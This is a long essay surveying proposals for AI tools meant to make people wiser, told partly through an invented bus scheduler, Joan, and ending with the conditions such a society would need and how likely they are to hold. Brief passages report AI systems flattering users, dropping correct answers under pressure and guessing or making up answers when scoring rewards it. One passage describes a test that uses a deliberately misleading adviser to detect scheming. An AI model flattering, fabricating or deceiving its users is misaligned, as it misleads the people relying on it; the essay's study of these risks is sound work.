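Joan is an invented character who schedules buses in a river town where the tools from Forethought's sketches are in everyday use. Her reactions to them are guesswork.

One morning a woman reads that new housing upstream has doubled the risk of a bad flood. She sees from a card beside the sentence that this figure comes from a single gauge, and that the best estimate for her street has risen from one year in thirty to one in twenty-five. Over the ten years she expects to stay, her chance of a bad flood has gone from about 29% to 34% (1 − (24/25)^10). This is less alarming than the article but still unpleasant. She can't know whether the river will flood, and she has to decide whether five percentage points are a reason to move.

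Forethought's rhetoric highlighter would use different colours for different kinds of manipulation, and readers could hide any kind they didn't want to see. Joan could also ask Forethought's recommender for something challenging, or for something "light but not mindless". It would learn when she'd later be glad she had stopped reading and gone for a walk. She would probably finish the news sooner than she used to. She might also enjoy it less, if she used to like being furious with the other side.

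That evening her brother Neil insists that the flood of 1968 never reached the church, and the official map supports this. Joan has always believed it did, because their mother described standing in the water at the church door. The provenance tool traces the map to surveyors who arrived three weeks after the water went down. It also finds a parish bill for a new church floor that spring, and estimates an 80% chance that water got in. Then it finds an address list that shows their mother living in another city that winter.

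Joan is probably right about the flood, but she has lost a story she loved. Neil correctly replies that 80% isn't proof, and adds that his own assistant disagrees. His assistant might imitate him, as *Guardian Angels* proposes, and so argue much as he would. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack any tool that rates them badly, and perhaps to build rival tools.

If both assistants are honest, Joan and Neil can compare the evidence and find where they differ. They might disagree only about whether the church replaced its floor because of water or dry rot, which is a much smaller question than the one they started with. But if Joan's complaint is that Neil never believed anything their mother said, the floor may not be what they are really quarrelling about.

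A woman writes Neil a sharp message. Her AI "guardian angel" detects that she is tired and angry, and offers to hold the message, soften it or let a friend read it first. An AI reflection coach could help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want. She still has to judge whether sending the message would be a mistake or whether Neil needs to hear it. Today she might instead ask a flattering chatbot, which would probably agree with her.

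### A treatment and a vote

Later that month, Joan's doctor finds a small, slow-growing tumour in her thyroid. She can have an operation now, or wait and have regular scans. Her briefing system produces these estimates, which are invented for this example.

| | Operate now | Wait and scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer spreads within ten years | 1% | 2% |
| Permanently hoarse voice | 5% | 0% |

Joan, who sings in a choir, is considering an operation that would lower the chance of her disease spreading by one percentage point but raise the chance of ruining her voice by five. Doctors could probably still treat the disease if it spread. On these figures, she should have the operation only if the disease spreading would be more than five times as bad for her as losing her voice, and nobody can look up that comparison for her.

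The estimates are uncertain as well. Suppose the chance of a spread while she waits is somewhere between 1% and 6%. At 1%, the operation gains her nothing, but at 6% it is worthwhile if a spread would be even slightly worse than a ruined voice. Forethought's briefing system would show a confidence level for each point and let her rerun the analysis with different assumptions. In its sketch of the system, Forethought warns that current models give good standard advice in standard situations but do worse as the details matter more.

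The figure for waiting might come from a model that compared Joan's scans with millions of others in a way no doctor could retrace. She could still check its record with earlier patients. In the Future of Life Institute interview, one speaker compared a wiser AI to a parent who tries to help a child understand a decision, but an adult with a tumour may not want to be treated like a child. Joan already relies on pathologists whose work she can't follow. However, she can get a second opinion from a pathologist who trained elsewhere, while a second AI system may have learned from much the same data as the first.

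When an election comes, reliability trackers show Joan which promises each candidate has kept. Vague promises are hard to score, and Forethought's best guess is to average the score over their plausible meanings. Suppose a candidate promised to "protect the riverside", and the council then built a flood wall, but some houses still flooded. The promise could mean that the council would build a wall or that no house would flood. If the tracker gives the first meaning a weight of 70%, the candidate gets 70% of the credit. A rival who plainly promised that no house would flood gets none. Forethought expects that politicians would soon learn to choose their words more carefully. Joan would then have to notice what they had avoided promising.

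In Wagner's America, Joan would vote for someone to argue over the welfare index, such as how much life expectancy should count against economic growth. That world also has *liquid democracy*, so she could give her vote to a person she trusts, who could pass it on to someone else. Neil cares more about growth than she does, so they could agree on every forecast and still vote for different people. Joan would probably spend less time working out which candidate was lying, but without a liar to vote against, she might find it harder to decide what she wanted.

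Some voters would reject the tools however accurate they were. The interviewer asked whether people with more democratic power might shut AI down. Oatley answered that AI has to earn trust through its results, and that people need to experience it as a kind of prosthetic that lets them do more. She saw a danger that people in her own world would feel the government had imposed it on them.

### What Joan might resent

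Joan, Forethought's example reader, reads 30 pages an hour, or 600 sentences. If the highlighter underlined 2% of them, she would see a correction every five minutes. In *Forethought on AI for wisdom*, an online discussion of the sketches, one person called such tools "AI nag-ware" and preferred private reflection and talking to trusted friends. Forethought's guardian angel is meant to start with a faint visual cue or a gentle question and save explicit warnings for serious cases. Users could also let it alert someone they trust, which might keep a gambler from losing their house but could also make users feel spied on.

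Joan's mistakes might also become public. The reliability tracker is mainly for public figures, but Forethought suggests a version for organisations, so that managers know whose predictions deserve attention. Suppose Joan says twenty times that she is 90% sure a bus will arrive on time. If she is well calibrated, about two of those buses will be late. A manager who understands this will trust her more, but one who complains about each late bus will teach her to stop making predictions. Public records might make people more forgiving, since everyone's errors would be visible, but they might also make it easier for bullies to look up their colleagues' mistakes.

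The loss of her mother's story is harder to remedy. Joan can't go back to believing it, and the correction has done her no practical good. She may reasonably wish she had never asked about it, yet still want the tool when she reads about her tumour.

### When machines make the discoveries

Joan never expected to discover anything, but some people build their lives around discovery. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread about a future in which AI does all necessary work, including his own. He compares today's researchers to Amundsen and Scott, who reached the South Pole just before motors made skis and dogsleds obsolete. Only one explorer can be first to a place, and if machines are first to every new idea, nobody can live a life of discovery any more.

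Lederman nevertheless comes to reject the idea that this would make the future worse overall. If aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, his life would be no less worthwhile, because he would still have relieved the same suffering. Some truths are also worth understanding no matter who found them first. Even if machines came up with every new argument in philosophy, people would still need to weigh them and make up their own minds.

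None of this consoles him much, because he was trained "to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it". He compares his grief to what people feel about the dying dialects of Val Camonica, an Italian valley. Those dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled. Old people there miss their former way of life but don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

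His deeper fear is that people would understand AI's projects no better than cockroaches understand ours, and so would no longer feel part of any great common effort. For a wiser society, this lack of understanding matters more than who gets the credit, because people who can't follow the best available reasoning have to take it on trust, as Joan does with her scans.

One reader, Jason Polak, objected that most people need goals beyond games. He added that we watch a high jumper to see a human jump, but want only the finished product from an artist or a thinker. Lederman replied that academics may depend on work for meaning more than other people do, and that we might learn to value human thought as we value human jumping. Another reader, who had been retired for four years, was happy with films and video games and wasn't looking for meaning.

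Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody's effort serves any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that losing paid work is only "shallow redundancy". Under "deep redundancy", machines could condition people's bodies while they slept and put knowledge straight into their brains, so there would be no practical reason to exercise or study.

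Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for any loss of meaning, and that AI could set people absorbing challenges. He also argues that someone who produces nothing of value may still find meaning by loving and appreciating what is good. Hammerton finds this plausible but objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so readers can't tell whether gaining one would make up for losing the other. Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a similar complaint that the book surveys possible answers when it should commit to one.

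Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten sorts Bostrom's answers by how strict people are about "cheating". The least strict could spend their days contemplating scientific truths that others have found. Stricter people might climb Everest on foot even though a machine could put them on the summit. The strictest want to make a real difference to somebody, and Bostrom can offer them little beyond religious ritual or honouring a dead grandmother's wishes.

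Alexander doubts that sport or religion would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift, there would be little reason to hold the contest. If superhuman minds established which religion was true, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. He wonders whether people who regretted learning such an answer could go somewhere to have it erased from their memory. He expects politics to last longer, because people would still have to settle questions such as whether to rescue a climber who had opted out of rescue and then changed his mind.

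### Having true beliefs and seeking them

Joan now has more true beliefs than she used to, but software found most of them. Whether she has become truth-seeking depends on how much of the searching a person has to do herself to qualify.

On a strict view she hasn't, because she made hardly any effort. If a new owner quietly changed the software's answers, she might believe the new ones just as readily. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay describes good epistemics as roughly the product of how hard people try to understand things and their ability to do so. If better tools double people's ability but they try half as hard, the product stays the same. Their beliefs might look fine for years, until they met a question that the tools handled badly.

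On a more generous view, seeking the truth has always largely meant asking someone who knows and listening to the answer. If a woman spent an afternoon with a good librarian and learned that her mother's story was false, few people would deny that she had sought the truth. Joan did much the same in two minutes, and she let the search continue after it began to suggest she was wrong. True beliefs are also useful wherever they come from, since a town that believes the right flood map can build its wall in the right place.

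The generous view seems right about Joan, but it doesn't apply to a neighbour who sees the same cards only because they came with his browser. He and Joan might give identical answers in a survey, but he, unlike Joan, might switch the cards off once they contradicted something he cared about. Researchers could test for this by letting people hide corrections to only their own party's claims and counting how many did.

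## What has to go right, and how likely it is

Joan's town has reliable tools, and most of her neighbours leave them switched on. At least six things would have to go right for a real society to look like that, and most writers on the subject focus on one or two of them.

### Six conditions

AI has to reason well about questions whose answers are hard to check, because the largest decisions depend on them. Forethought gives an example in which a mistake could mean handing the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating ones that are. Wei Dai worries that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests a way around this for forecasting. Systems that predict tomorrow's news can learn from huge numbers of results. Systems that predict up to a year ahead get fewer results, but enough to show which kinds of argument tend to work,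 and researchers would then apply those lessons to questions about the more distant future. He wants lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy do well. If a 100,000-word prompt gives good forecasts and nobody knows why, there is little reason to trust it on a new kind of question. The plan looks reasonable for geopolitics but less helpful for digital minds, because no shorter-range version of the question of whether they are conscious ever gets answered.

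Developers also have to train AI for truth rather than approval. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) notes that systems tuned to satisfy users tend to drop correct answers under pressure, and that the harm usually doesn't show at the time. Even training on correct answers can go wrong. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* describes a common scheme in which a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right then averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so it learns to guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The essay connects this with OpenAI's o3, an older model that made up answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor. Changing the scores is easy when somebody knows the answer, but much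 harder when the right response is "it depends" or "the question is confused".

People then have to be able to tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, and confident prose makes this difficult. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the advice does this even when it is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. So bad advice can lead people to a false belief when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. Finnveden proposes having one team make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible about forecasts, then checking whether the people it advises notice. If they don't, they should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about real decisions too.

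The fourth condition is that people want accurate answers, which may be the hardest to meet.

Access has to be broad, or a few people will use good information against everyone else. One reader of Forethought's essay argues that the best AI will always cost far more than what most people use, so its owners will win contests for resources and spend the winnings on even better AI. Forecasts currently cost eight dollars each, which is evidence against that view. But as AI takes over the work of building these tools, Forethought expects computing power to matter more and editorial judgement to matter less. Responsible groups tend to have more editorial judgement, so they would lose some of their advantage over anyone with the money to buy computing power.

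Finally, institutions have to act in time. Forethought points out that AI will make the world faster and more complicated as well as helping people understand it, so understanding could fall behind even if the tools improve every year. Institutions also don't always adopt methods that work. Finnveden thinks forecasting never spread widely among human professionals because professions change slowly and forecasting, though useful, wasn't enough to let outsiders beat people with experience in a field. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, partly because people already measure AI's performance with numbers.

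### Multiplying the conditions

If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 26% (0.8^6).

The 80% is invented, and the result depends on how many conditions the list is divided into. Splitting each condition in two and giving each half 80% lowers the answer to 7% (0.8^12). The method also makes detailed bad outcomes look unlikely. Gooen's permanent lock-in requires people to choose AI systems by their politics, believe what those systems say, distrust rival systems and stick with their choice for decades, among other things. Six such steps at 80% each also come to 26%.

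The least plausible assumption is that the conditions are independent, because they have causes in common. Suppose there is an even chance that the public comes to care a great deal about accuracy. If it does, each condition has a 95% chance of holding, since companies can sell honest models and politicians have a reason to act. If it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. Each condition's overall chance is still 80%, but the chance that all six hold rises to 41% (0.5 × 0.95^6 + 0.5 × 0.65^6). If the six always held or failed together, the chance that all of them hold would be 80%.

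The conditions could also conflict. Rapid progress might produce AI that reasons better but leave institutions less time to respond. The most accurate system might be unpleasant to talk to, as it is in Gooen's story. With enough such conflicts, the chance of meeting all six conditions could fall to zero even if each had an 80% chance by itself. If we know only that each condition has an 80% chance, the joint chance could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

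Partial success counts too. If the conditions are independent, there is a 39% chance that exactly five hold, and so a 66% chance that at least five do. If only five hold, how good the outcome is depends on which one is missing.

| The only condition that fails | What the society might be like |
|---|---|
| AI reasons well where checking is hard | Excellent at medicine and tax, poor at deciding whether to build the next AI system |
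| Developers train for truth | People can see that every system flatters them, but have nothing better to use |
| People can tell which systems are reliable | Good systems exist, and people find them by luck or advertising |
| People want accurate answers | Companies use good systems at work, and voters ignore them |
| Access is broad | A well-informed minority and a public that has to trust it |
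| Institutions act in time | Everyone knows the plain will flood, and the ministry builds on it anyway |

Most of these societies would still be wiser than ours in some ways, but two failures together can be much worse than either alone. For example, if developers train AI for approval and people can't tell, broad access means that more people use AI that flatters them.

### Why people might not want accurate answers

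Political scientists have a theory, called *rational ignorance*, that studying politics isn't worth a voter's time because the knowledge brings each voter so little (*About this Issue*, Cato Unbound). The law professor Ilya Somin defended the theory in the same online magazine in 2013, citing a 2006 survey in which only 42% of Americans could name the three branches of their federal government. Political knowledge had hardly risen in decades, despite more education, cable news and the internet.

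Studying a ballot takes much less time with AI. The New Republic mentions a man in Baltimore who had spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot and needed one hour when Claude summarised the candidates. Whether this makes studying worthwhile depends on what a voter cares about.

Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election and values her time at $20 an hour. Studying has a 1% chance of switching her vote from the worse candidate to the better one. If the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to her, and she cares only about herself, studying is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent, so she won't spend even a second on it. But if she also cares about her 100 million fellow citizens, and the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of them, studying is worth $100. That easily justifies one hour of her time, at $20, but not 20 hours, at $400. On this theory,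 AI that makes research faster helps public-spirited people who were short of time. The man in Baltimore had put in 20 hours without AI, so his case is weak evidence about voters who never did any research.

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman rejects the theory that voters stay ignorant because information is hard to get. In *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior* (Cato Unbound, 2013), he argues that if the theory were right, ignorance should have fallen when information became very easy to get. He thinks people stay ignorant because they believe they already know enough. They can't judge the value of a fact they don't know exists.

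The two theories favour different tools. If the obstacle is the effort of becoming informed, a chatbot that makes it easy to get answers should help. If Friedman is right, many people will never ask, and the useful tools are those that show people information they didn't request, such as a note under a post, though people are also most likely to find these annoying. Friedman and Somin agree that people study more when they have to justify their conclusions to others, as jurors do. That is a reason to give some decisions to small citizens' assemblies, where each member has real influence and has to explain her views to the rest.

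Some people want to avoid the truth for reasons other than effort. Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation, suspects that motivation may be most of the problem. In a comment on Forethought's essay, he describes "tribal cognition", in which people say and even believe things mainly to build and keep alliances. They do this more when they feel threatened, because allies offer protection, and when the truth is so hard to find that looking for it brings little reward. Manipulators can create both conditions. They can exaggerate a danger and present themselves as the defence against it, and they can flood people with contradictory claims. The flood works even if nobody believes the claims, because people correctly conclude that they can't tell what is true and rely on their own side instead.

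In Joan's town, a resident whose friends all oppose a new flood wall has almost no chance of deciding the referendum, but she will certainly lose some goodwill if she says the wall is needed. AI can make the truth nearly effortless to learn without changing how much goodwill people lose by saying it. They might even lose more, because AI progress could bring serious crises, worry and fear, as Forethought warns. People may therefore feel most threatened when society most needs them to think clearly.

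Sourbut adds that people's willingness to understand depends partly on their ability to do so. Better tools could make honest inquiry more rewarding, and so make people more willing to try it. According to Video Highlight's summary of his interview, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)*, he accepts there is a "demand problem" but sees a lot of hidden demand. Community Notes is a fair example, since people adopted it quickly once the notes appeared inside an app they already used, although the notes seldom win approval on the subjects where loyalty matters most.

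### Choices that are easier to make early

Finnveden gives several reasons why early decisions might have lasting effects. One is that people today reason much worse than they could with the available evidence and talent, because political and selfish interests distort their beliefs. Those interests won't disappear when AI arrives. Bad reasoning also makes it harder to recognise good methods, and Finnveden warns in *Project ideas* that sufficiently bad conditions might not correct themselves.

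His most original argument is that people should agree on methods before anyone knows whom the methods will favour. Suppose two parties disagree about what a flood wall would do, and are considering letting an AI system settle the question. Each party gains 10 if the system sides with it and loses 10 if it doesn't. Each believes its own case and puts its chance of winning at 70%, so each expects to gain 4 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) and agrees to use the system. If they waited until the system had published its answer, the losing party would refuse, because agreeing would mean a certain loss of 10.

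This works only if the parties believe what they say. A party that privately doubts its case will avoid the test, though voters can learn something from that. The loser may also break the agreement. On many subjects it is already too late for such an agreement, because anyone can ask today's chatbots about vaccines or stolen elections and see which side they support. The argument works best for questions that have not yet become partisan.

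Both parties would also need reason to trust the system. Finnveden suggests that groups with different politics could each inspect it, or could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. He would consider banning payments to developers for making their AI more favourable to the payer. He is more wary of laws against blatant falsehoods, which could help if courts applied them sensibly but could also become political weapons. The New Republic describes a proposal for the US Federal Trade Commission to treat steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud. This could also become a political weapon, because somebody would have to decide which objectives are ideological.

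Finnveden can also imagine leading AI companies either working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis or using their systems almost entirely for technical research, though he admits this may only reflect his own ignorance. Being able to imagine both is a weak argument for path dependence, but the order of events does matter. If AI can create a new danger a year before it can analyse one, better analysis later may be of little use. Forethought adds that some tool will win people's early trust anyway, so developers who worry that the public will trust the wrong one shouldn't hold back their own.

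### Earlier hopes

People expected earlier ways of sharing knowledge to make humanity wiser too. Gutenberg was printing with movable type by about 1450. Printers spread the new astronomy and anatomy, but they also published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for hunting witches that first appeared in the 1480s and went through more than a dozen editions within a few decades. The first scientific journals did not start until 1665. Printing let scholars check one another's work, but they took about two centuries to build institutions that did so regularly.

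In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells proposed something more deliberate, a permanent world encyclopaedia that specialists would keep up to date and people everywhere could consult on microfilm. He hoped a shared picture of reality would unite people mentally and help prevent war. The Second World War began the following year, before anyone had built the encyclopaedia, so it didn't test his idea. Wikipedia, launched in 2001 and written mostly by volunteers, provides much of what he wanted. Wells was largely right that such an encyclopaedia was possible, but much too hopeful about its effect on politics.

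Supporters of the early web were just as hopeful. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow promised "a civilization of the Mind in Cyberspace" that would be more humane and fair than the world that governments had made. Seventeen years later, according to Somin's evidence, Americans knew about as little of their political system as before. This evidence doesn't support the prediction that the web would make voters more ignorant, either. An average may also hide large gains among people who wanted to learn, such as patients who could now read medical research.

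These cases are good evidence that making knowledge available does not by itself make people want it or governments use it. But they are a poor guide to what AI will do, because books cannot check claims for their readers or adjust their arguments to flatter them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models to print and internet search, and also to markets and state bureaucracies, because the models reorganise information as well as spread it. AI might therefore do some of the checking that took scholars two centuries to organise, but it might also mislead people in ways that print could not.

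Three famous disappointments are also a biased sample. Weather forecasting has improved enormously since Wells's time, and people rely on it every day. They find out within days whether a forecast was right, they can get caught in the rain if they ignore it, and they face little social pressure over which forecast to believe. If AI makes people wiser, it will probably do so first on questions where feedback is quick, people bear the consequences of their own mistakes, and their friends don't much care what they believe.

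### Who expects what

Nobody seems to have published a probability for the wise outcome as a whole. The nearest estimates are for different questions. Vassar gives a 70% chance that a society like "Hall of Mirrors" would collapse before 2045, and MacAskill expects humanity, if it survives, to achieve 5–10% of the future's possible value.

Some people expect things to go badly by default. Wei Dai thinks the world is already on his more pessimistic path, though he has some hope that the current way of training AI will stall outside mathematics and programming, and that whatever replaces it will reason better where feedback is scarce. Vassar thinks the divided world he describes is close to the best case. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) argues that AI could improve people's reasoning more than any earlier tool, but that "this will not happen by default". Several of its 30 authors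 ran the experiments on conspiracy beliefs and persuasion. They have seen AI correct false beliefs in a laboratory, but don't assume it will do so outside one. The paper also predicts that persuasion, loss of skill and feedback loops will make one another worse. These are warnings about what will happen if nobody acts, and they don't imply that nobody will.

Forethought says the outcome could be good or bad. Gooen tells a bleak story but expects a mix of good and bad, with future tensions resembling past ones. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), he argues that people underrate AI's potential for strategic thinking. *Building Political Superintelligence* rejects both "hopeless optimism" and "pointless pessimism", and treats the outcome as something people can influence.

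The hopeful writers make claims of very different strength. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's effect on reasoning to be mixed but positive overall. Matthews and Williams think chatbots are already moving people towards a shared, better-informed picture of the world, though Williams calls his own thesis highly speculative. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an advanced society will certainly be *able* to have very good forecasting and public reasoning, much as it will certainly know that germs cause disease. He still worries about whether society will get there well, and Wells's encyclopaedia shows how wide the gap between ability and achievement can be.

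These writers are not independent of one another. Finnveden, MacAskill and Moorhouse have all written for Forethought, and Sourbut took part in a workshop that shaped Forethought's essay. Many of them also want to build the tools, and people who thought the project hopeless would probably work on something else. Critics have interests too. The philosopher Joshua May and his co-writers argue that intellectuals whose livelihoods AI threatens have become too willing to accept weak arguments against it.

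Surveys reach more people but use narrower questions. *Graphic* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports how 301 experts expected AI to affect various human abilities by 2035.

| Ability or attitude | Mostly worse | Mostly better | About equal | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking deeply about complex ideas | 50% | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| Trust in widely shared values and norms | 48% | 10% | 24% | 11% |
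| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36% | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 25% | 3% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 23% | 5% |

Of the five abilities and attitudes in the table, the experts were most pessimistic about depth of thought and shared values, but more of them expected decisions to get better than worse. Both could happen if people think less but get better advice. According to PRSA's *In the Future, Will We Outsource Our Human Capabilities to AI?* (2025), 50% of the experts expected the overall effect on people to be good and bad in about equal measure, 23% expected it to be mostly bad, and 16% mostly good. These figures are shares of experts, not the probability of each outcome.

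The respondents also don't represent experts in general. The center invited more than 4,000 experts to its next survey and 386 replied, under 10%, according to The Center Square. The American public seems gloomier. In Elon University's *Poll*, more adults expected harm than benefit for all 12 human capacities it covered, including empathy and moral judgement, by 49% to 8%.

Finnveden says his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, because very few powerful people want a takeover and many underestimate the danger. Most of that gain might be achievable if the people who run a few companies and governments judged the risk correctly before they acted, even without a wise public, broad access or an end to tribal politics.
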